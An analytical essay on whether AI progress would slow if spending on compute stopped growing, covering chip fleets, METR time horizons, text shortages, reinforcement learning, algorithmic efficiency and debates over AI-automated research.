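If a company keeps its old chips, each year's purchases add to its stock. This is why Epoch AI expects the supply of compute to keep growing for years even if spending stays flat.

Suppose a company's yearly purchases of compute grew 3.3× a year until spending leveled off. If it bought 1 unit in the last year of that growth, it had bought 0.30 units the year before, 0.09 the year before that, and so on, for a total of 1.43. With level spending and price-performance rising 1.4× a year, it buys 1.4 units in the first year after that, 1.96 in the second and 2.74 in the third. Its total compute grows to 2.83, 4.79 and 7.54 units. If spending instead halves and stays there, each of those three yearly purchases is half as large.

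The table gives the yearly growth of the fleet in both cases, with chips that last indefinitely, five years or three.

| Year after the boom | Level spending, no retirements | Five-year life | Three-year life | Halved spending, no retirements | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 1.7× | 1.7× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
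| 3 | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| 4 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 5 | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.4× |

Retirements slow growth little at first, because the company bought so few chips in earlier years. They slow it most when the many chips bought in the last boom year wear out. If spending halves and chips last three years, this happens in year 3, and the fleet grows only 14%. The fleet never shrinks in this example, though it would if spending fell much further.

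If a company's spending stays level and it retires no chips, its fleet grows 5.3-fold in three years, while a system built from one year's purchases grows 2.7-fold. The company could therefore enlarge its training runs faster than 1.4× a year for a while by combining chips of several ages. Older chips slow down a run unless the software divides the work to suit them. Keeping every chip would also require more buildings and electricity each year, so the company's total costs would rise even with level chip purchases.

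A lab that rents does not get this benefit. Its yearly bill pays for the whole fleet, old chips included, so a constant bill buys more compute only as rents fall. If rents fall as fast as price-performance improves, the lab's fleet grows 1.4× a year from the first year. The fleet could shrink if a shortage pushes rents up. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a freeze in spending would slow their compute growth sooner than Google's or Meta's.

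### Larger runs on the same budget

A developer can also get a bigger training run without spending more or waiting for better chips. The last column of the table converts each gain into years of hardware progress at 1.4× a year.

| Change | Gain | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| The run lasts six months instead of three | 2× | 2.1 years |
| Training gets 80% of the fleet instead of 30% | 2.7× | 2.9 years |
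| Three equal labs combine their systems | 3× | 3.3 years |
| The new system reuses old buildings and power supply | 1.5× | 1.2 years |

Longer runs are the simplest way to increase training compute on a fixed budget, but they delay the model's release and keep the chips from other work. A year-long run would use four times the compute of a three-month run on the same chips, but competitors might release several models in that time. Giving training 80% of the fleet for half a year would leave little for the customers whose payments fund the chips.

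Three labs could combine their systems only if they had compatible chips and agreed on who would own the model. Competition authorities might also object. Labs that no longer expected to raise more money on their own would have the strongest reason to try.

The most likely change is that companies would reuse their buildings, because chips wear out or become uncompetitive long before buildings do. Once the site and its power supply exist, the third of the budget that paid for them can buy computing equipment. The site's power supply then limits how much equipment it can run. If calculations per watt keep improving 1.4× a year, replacing all the chips after five years gives 5.4 times the compute from the same electricity. But newer chips may cost more per watt, as Jensen Huang expects, and a fixed budget would then fill only part of the site.

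Together, all four changes would enlarge a training run about 24-fold, as much as nine years of hardware getting cheaper would. A developer could use them to keep runs growing for several years after spending stopped rising, but each would work only once, and growth would then return to the rate at which chips improve per dollar.

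## How much would AI capabilities slow?

If compute grew only 1.4× a year, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would probably grow at about a quarter of its earlier rate. This estimate assumes that progress in methods also depends on compute, and that AI researchers can't make up for the missing compute. The slowdown would become obvious only two or three years after compute growth fell. A shortage of text would make the slowdown worse, because each increase in compute would improve models less.

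### Linking task length to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the main attempt to quantify such a slowdown. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives each model more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and an AI that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

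The model has two equations. The first says that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C, multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the methods:

Y = F(A × C)

If better methods make every FLOP count double, A doubles. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that a lab spends on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β sets how much harder each improvement is than the last. In the long run, methods improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the two equations combine into

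growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. All these growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 4× a year is 2× a year.

The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025, so in this model e must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. With these values, the horizon grows almost as fast as compute, increasing about 7.7 times when compute increases tenfold.

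If spending froze, compute growth would fall from 3.55× to 1.4× a year, which is 27% of the earlier rate in logarithmic terms. By that result, a horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every 26 months, and one that used to double every four months would double every 15.

Two quantities can grow steadily together without one causing the other, so Whitfill and colleagues looked for separate evidence. If they are right, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. They tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

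A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups that Whitfill and colleagues compared, and 95% after they corrected for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The lines still flatten somewhat at the top. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right for 30 data points from two families.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that compute is the only input to research. In a version that also includes human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could weaken the link between compute growth and horizon growth much more, but this possibility is excluded from the model by assumption.

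### The delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. They assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would keep rising at the 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute follows its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. They compared the resulting horizons with those expected if the old trend continued.

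| Tasks that take a person | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, with diminishing returns | 50% | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the growth they need falls after the slowdown. If growth drops to a fraction s of its old rate, a milestone that was due T years after the drop is late by

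T × (1/s − 1)

years. With s at 27%, as in a spending freeze, a milestone due one year after the drop comes 2.8 years late, and one due after three years comes more than eight years late. An 80% success rate works like a harder milestone, since AI reaches any given task length at 80% later than at 50%.

The last row lets e fall as compute rises, to account for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. This fits the data slightly better and more than triples the delay for one-week tasks. If returns to compute are diminishing, the delays in the other rows are therefore too short.

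### Time horizons in 2026

The study's baseline is already out of date. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12.

The doubling time had been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, estimates a doubling every 3.6 months, or growth of about 10× a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest measurements, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's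 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

Faster growth in the horizon would remove some of the delays. If the horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches 167 hours, a working month, in about May 2027. In the study's projection, compute growth slows only around 2028, too late to delay that milestone. The horizon would reach tasks that take a person a year in mid-2028, and the slowdown could still delay that.

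These horizons are uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

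Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that AI has almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues, because their steady growth rate includes the easier increase. It also makes the fast growth since that increase more impressive.

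Horizons in real work are much shorter than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Fitting a curve to each pair gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is still a doubling time of about five months. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds from OpenAI's data that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

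The recent acceleration also tests the claim that progress is proportional to compute. METR found from Anthropic's internal data that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that compute for experiments had probably grown as well, which would reduce AI's contribution to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, progress tracks compute more closely than METR's result suggests, because the study counts experiments as part of research compute.

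### Why a slowdown would show late

Whitfill and colleagues assume that horizons respond to compute at once, because they expect the transition to be short. Their equation for methods nevertheless implies a delay. If experimental compute stopped growing altogether, progress in methods would fall by half after

1 / (λ × g)

years, where g is the earlier logarithmic growth of compute. At 3.55× a year g is 1.27, so progress would halve in about ten months if λ is 1, meaning that twice the experiments bring twice the pace of discovery. It would take 19 months if λ is 0.5. If compute kept growing 1.4× a year, the halving would take between 1.3 and 2.7 years. A lab whose compute has just tripled has many ideas that it could not afford to test before, and it takes time to work through them.

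A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimates a longer delay. If growth in compute slows greatly by 2029, the commenter expects that progress won't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because labs need time to learn how to do much bigger training runs. They have to build the software infrastructure, find the data and avoid serious mistakes during the run. The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding both compute and staff immediately, progress in methods would halve after two or three years. Labs that are no longer rushing to expand could also learn to use their existing people and machines better. Companies that own their chips would have extra time, because their fleets would keep growing faster than 1.4× a year for a while.

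However, some methods work only at large scale, and a lab may not discover them until it trains a bigger model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, mentions this as a reason progress in methods could slow considerably once training runs stop growing. The delay would then be shorter than the reply suggests.

Models released in 2029 and 2030 could keep improving quickly even if construction had already stalled, so good results in those years would give investors and forecasters little evidence about whether AI could keep advancing without larger systems.

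### The shortage of text

Pretraining benefits fully from more compute only if there is also more text to learn from. The best number of tokens (fragments of text) to train on depends on the model's design, and the designs that use compute most efficiently need the most text.

Most large models are now sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, while dense models use all of them. A sparse model learns more from the same compute, but each part of it is trained on only some of the tokens, so the whole model needs more text. Nesov took his figures from a January 2025 study. It found that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about 3 times that of a dense model when a model uses one parameter in eight, and about 6 times when it uses one in 32. Meta had found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for its large dense model, so the best number for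 the sparser design would be about 240 per active parameter.

At six FLOP per active parameter for each token, and 240 tokens per parameter, a run of C FLOP wants

D = √(40 × C)

tokens. For the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Nesov expected from a $140 billion system, D is about 1,400 trillion. The open models of 2025 with the largest disclosed datasets, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, used 36 and 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before any filtering, and much of that is junk.

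Developers can train on the same text more than once. In experiments from 2023, repeating a dataset up to about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions were still somewhat useful. Nesov's 1,400 trillion tokens could be 100 trillion repeated 14 times, which he thought would probably not work well. Repeating those 100 trillion five times would supply 500 trillion tokens of nearly full value, or about a third of the total. Choosing which text to repeat also helps. Repeating the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia gave better results than using the whole dataset once.

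One commenter doubted that these results carry over to today's datasets, because the experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens already explains the same ideas many times in different words, so training on it five times may add much less. Another reply explained that more text still helps because some facts appear only once in a hundred billion tokens or less often, and a model needs several examples to learn them.

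The amount of text a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would raise the amount of text needed by another factor of 45. Nesov expected that increase to take until about 2050 at constant spending. He concluded that it would improve pretrained models less than the first increase, even though compute would grow by the same factor.

Nesov has since estimated the effect for the next few years. In his 2026 projection, labs have about 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text, which is enough for the models of 2026. Later models have to make up the shortage by repeating data and using more parameters than would otherwise be best. The last two rows of the table follow from his estimate that the second gain is about 1.5 times smaller than the first on a logarithmic scale.

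| | Models of 2026 to 2028 | Models of 2028 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in pretraining compute | 15× | 11× |
| Gain from sparser designs | 2× | none |
| Data wanted by the later model, compared with supply | 4.5× | 15× |
| Gain in effective compute | about 20× | about 7× |
| The same gain per year | 4.5× | 1.9× |

Nesov illustrates these numbers with known models. He expects the 2028 model to improve on the 2026 model about as much as Anthropic's Mythos 5 improves on its Sonnet 4.5 of autumn 2025. The improvement from the 2028 model to the 2031 model would be smaller, about the gap between Mythos 5 and a model halfway between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These comparisons depend on guesses about how large the companies' models are and leave out any sudden advance in methods.

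In this projection, the yearly gain from pretraining falls by more than half even though spending on training systems still rises about 1.6× a year. If spending froze, compute would grow 2.7-fold in three years instead of 11-fold.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning could make the text shortage less important, because it needs problems with checkable answers instead of text. In 2025 many researchers doubted that it could sustain progress by itself, because they suspected that it mostly helped a model use abilities it already had from pretraining.

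The evidence came from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in a test each time it tries. On average, it solves 2% of the problems on the first attempt and 87% within a hundred attempts. Now suppose that after reinforcement learning it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the others. It now solves 35 times as many on the first attempt, but the original model solves more if both get more than about 60 attempts at each problem.

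A 2025 study from Tsinghua University found this pattern in real models. Reinforcement learning improved results when the models had few attempts at each problem, but the original model overtook the trained one somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Changing the training method hardly moved this crossing point, and more training tended to lower it. Nesov inferred that the original model's success rate at the crossing point might be a ceiling for any amount of such training. In another experiment, ordinary training on only 1,000 worked examples brought a model close to the results of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model already had the ability.

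One objection, already raised in 2025, was that a model DeepSeek had trained to write formal proofs kept improving with more attempts, solving 86.6% of problems within 1,024 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192. Nesov replied that nobody had compared it with the original model over the same number of attempts. Another commenter pointed out that a ceiling need not stop progress. If the trained model solves on its first attempt problems that the original needed a hundred attempts to solve, its answers can be used to train a new model, whose ceiling should be higher. The cycle could repeat, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can reject wrong answers.

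Results since then have made the ceiling look much less important. In August 2025, Greenblatt still found that large increases in reinforcement learning had sped up progress somewhat but had produced no very large jumps. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *AI #196*, the proof was first 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Claude later cut it to 76,000. A model straight out of pretraining seems very unlikely to have found such a proof in 400 attempts.

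It is unclear from the proof where the ability came from, because Claude also had more pretraining than the small models in the 2025 experiments, far more computing time for the problem and a mathematician's guidance, and nobody has published a pass@k comparison for it. But a forecaster doesn't need to separate these causes, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and long searches together have produced results far beyond what seemed possible from the 2025 evidence.

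It is less clear how far these gains extend beyond tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests included some that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If training compute stopped growing, progress on abilities like these could slow most, because they may depend more on pretraining and therefore on scarce text.

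### Ord's case that progress has become expensive

Even if reinforcement learning works, it may be using up gains that labs can make only once. The philosopher Toby Ord made this case in early 2026. He accepted that prediction error still fell with compute as scaling laws predict, but he thought each tenfold increase had become less useful, perhaps because labs had already used all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add. He also thought yearly growth in pretraining compute for leading models had fallen from more than 10× to less than 3×. OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice the training compute of GPT-4, which was almost three years old. GPT-4.5 had used ten times as much as GPT-4, and OpenAI soon withdrew it.

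In Ord's view, progress had come to depend on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer when people use them. Both need exponentially more compute for steady gains. Expanding reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it started so small. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons* also projects that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

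Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord suspects that this makes time horizons look better than they should, since a benchmark that leaves out cost will show progress even if the price of each success is rising steeply. OpenAI's use of AI somewhat supports him. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If the number of chips were fixed, using more of them for reasoning would leave fewer for training.

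In reply to the first part of the argument, Nesov says pretraining paused because a model has to fit in the memory of a few closely linked machines to answer quickly. By his estimates, the best model that a lab could have trained in 2024 had about 4.2 trillion parameters, but the machines of the time could serve only about 1.3 trillion at an acceptable speed. The machines of 2026 can serve at least 20 trillion, twice what the best model needs. Ord thinks this explains the stall but isn't evidence against it. Still, the newer machines have removed the obstacle, and pretraining has grown again. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 probably used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 60 times as much as GPT-4.

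A second reply is that the value of AI rises along with its costs. OpenAI argues that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next increase in compute. One commenter asked whether a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, as it would be at a constant hourly wage. If so, more than doubling the compute to complete it would not be worthwhile. The commenter thought this was too simple. Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which suggests the same.

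Ord expected little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable slowdown from 2027, so the fast progress of 2026 does not refute his forecast. METR is more optimistic about the coming year. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no sign at Anthropic that methods, compute or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

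## Could better methods and AI-run research replace extra compute?

Better methods could replace some of the missing compute, but probably not all of it for long. Each year they cut the training compute needed for a given capability several-fold, a much bigger gain than the 1.4× from cheaper hardware. But part of that gain appears only because labs keep training larger models, and finding new methods also takes compute for experiments. AI that does the research itself might get around these limits. By late 2026 it was doing a good deal of research, but nobody had shown that it could keep progress going on a fixed number of chips.

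Analysts multiply training compute by the gain from better methods and call the result effective compute. If methods improve 3× a year and compute grows 3.55×, effective compute grows about 10.7×. If compute grew only 1.4×, methods would have to improve 7.6× a year for effective compute to grow as fast. In logarithmic terms, methods would have to improve almost twice as fast, and researchers would have much less new compute for experiments.

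### How fast methods improve

If an older method needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level of capability and a new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is 3×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to estimate the yearly gain. The first tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a chosen level of capability. The second fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release dates. Data for both are scarce because companies rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy.

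The estimates vary widely. The best known, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets higher figures by comparing later models with Meta's LLaMA families. The highest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
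| Ho and colleagues | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4–8× | mostly pretraining |
| MIRI | 16–60× | matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | all training |

MIRI's estimate is the least relevant to a leading lab. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, a gain of more than 30×. But distillation only works if someone has already trained the stronger model.

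The other estimates also have serious problems. The statistical approach assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could make one estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

### Why AI gets cheaper to use

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

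The 13× combines better methods, cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, and Roodman and Bye do not separate them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separated them in *The Price of Progress* (2025) for an earlier period, April 2024 to November 2025, when prices fell 5–10× a year. They looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to cost. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about 3× a year to methods.

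If methods contributed 3× a year and hardware 1.4×, that leaves a factor of about 3.1× a year out of the 13×. Falling margins can hardly explain all of that. Over three years they would have had to cut prices 30-fold, which is possible only if sellers originally charged at least 30 times their costs. If margins did not change, methods would account for about 9× a year. The true contribution of methods is probably between 3× and 9× a year.

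Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. The early drop may be faster because the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, though Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the study did not test this. At the later rate, costs fall by a factor of 4.7 a year. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the effect of better hardware leaves 3.4, close to Gundlach and colleagues' result. Better methods may therefore make established capabilities about 3× cheaper each year, while new ones get cheaper faster for several reasons.

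A lab with a fixed number of chips would gain from this only indirectly. At most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers and free users. If the same work took a third of the compute, the company could give research and training about a third more. It would get this gain only once, and only if customers didn't use more AI when it cost less. They usually do use more. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the best models rose 3–18× a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

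### Methods that need scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that progress in methods depends on growing compute. Earlier work had found that methods became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team removed known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements were worth less than 2×, and all of them together were worth less than 10×.

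Two changes explained most of the rest. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The second was a better balance between training data and parameter count. Both help more at larger scale. The researchers extrapolate that these two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured in logarithms.

Epoch AI reports that in the same experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Its advantage grew roughly as C^0.42, where C is compute. If compute grows 3.55× a year, the measured gain over the LSTM grows 1.7× a year without any new invention. If compute grows only 1.4× a year, the gain grows 1.15×. Some of the progress that analysts credit to better methods therefore comes from more compute, and it would slow if compute growth slowed.

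This evidence comes from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters and less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of better data. Labs now filter their training text, write some of it with AI and pay for problems aimed at particular skills. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Such progress might continue with a fixed number of chips.

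New methods also need testing at scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. Other methods work only in larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. This is why labs use so much of their compute for experiments, and why Whitfill and colleagues assumed that progress in methods follows the amount of compute used for experiments.

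### Can researchers take the place of compute?

Economists would ask how easily a lab can replace experiments with more or better thinking. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a lab uses σ% more compute per researcher. A common formula for research output F, with compute K and labor L given equal weight, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

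Labor can be people or AI systems. The table shows how much faster research goes if labor grows and compute stays the same.

| σ | 10× the labor | 100× | 1,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is below 1, research hits a ceiling unless the lab adds compute, however many researchers it adds. If the elasticity is above 1, the lab can eventually make up for a lack of extra compute by adding labor. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a value of exactly 1, which means there is no ceiling, but each gain takes much more labor.

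Even a high ceiling may not sustain progress for long, because ideas get harder to find. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff 2.3×. With the paper's two-thirds weight on compute, research input grew 3.2× a year while methods improved steadily. If compute stopped growing, a 2× ceiling would allow about seven months of growth at that rate, and a 32× ceiling would allow three years.

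Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labor good substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

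The two estimates use the same data but define the compute input differently. The first counts raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages while labs bought far more of it per employee, and this suggests that compute can substitute for labor. The second counts experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. As those models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that research needs both compute and labor.

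Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the second estimate depends on that number. The estimates do show that the main dispute is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

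### Davidson's case for a software-driven acceleration

If AI systems can do the research, better methods might speed up the discovery of even better ones. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling the researchers more than doubles efficiency, each round is faster than the last. People call this a software intelligence explosion.

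Tom Davidson, who co-wrote a report on this possibility, argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute need not prevent such an explosion. Economists' usual estimates of σ imply that unlimited labor could speed up AI research by at most 2–100 times, and the estimate for US manufacturing, about 0.7, gives a limit of 6 times. But these estimates come from places where the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

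Davidson also points out that when better software makes training twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Skeptics answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and those do not take less compute as the frontier advances. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute for a decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet that progress has not slowed.

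That reply is weaker if Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are right that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few old ideas. Such progress could continue with fewer near-frontier experiments, so its steadiness would not be evidence that labs can do without them.

Davidson gives more weight to the argument that labs can improve AI in several ways, some of which don't need compute-intensive experiments. They could extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, or improve the software around a finished model. A shortage of compute would stop the acceleration only if it blocked all of these.

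Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would not limit the acceleration until late. Values near 1 allow a very large speedup, but the ceiling at the lower end depends on the weights. At 0.83, it falls from 32× to 7.6× if compute gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half. A reply to Davidson's post objects to all such ceilings because they assume that labs now have compute and labor in balance. The same formula would imply that a lab with today's chips and a single slow researcher could never become more than a few times faster by adding researchers, which is absurd.

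Ho and Whitfill quantify the case against Davidson. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once, so a self-sustaining acceleration needs r above 1. If methods improve 3× a year, OpenAI's figures give an r of about 0.95. If σ is 1 and only labor grows, they cut r by two-thirds, to 0.32. Epoch AI's newer guess of 10× a year raises r to 2.0, or 0.67 after the cut. The reduced r would pass 1 only if methods improved more than 30× a year. But if Davidson is right that software gains multiply experiments as well as researchers, the cut does not apply, and an r of 2.0 would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

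A large number of AI researchers would also be limited by the time experiments take and by the need to make some discoveries one after another. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that difficulties in dividing up the work and recombining the results could delay an explosion even after AI has fully automated research.

The two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's article leans against an explosion and predicts strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. A far smaller improvement would make up for the compute growth lost to a spending freeze, and AI might achieve it even if r never reached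 1.

### AI research by AI in 2026

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI does useful research work. It is less clear how much of this would still hold if the amount of compute were fixed.

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, but their success rate varied widely by type of task. According to OpenAI's November report on research acceleration, they succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models. These figures measure completed tasks rather than discoveries, and the agents also use a lot of compute. At October's rate, the median researcher's use of AI would cost about $600,000 a year at list prices.

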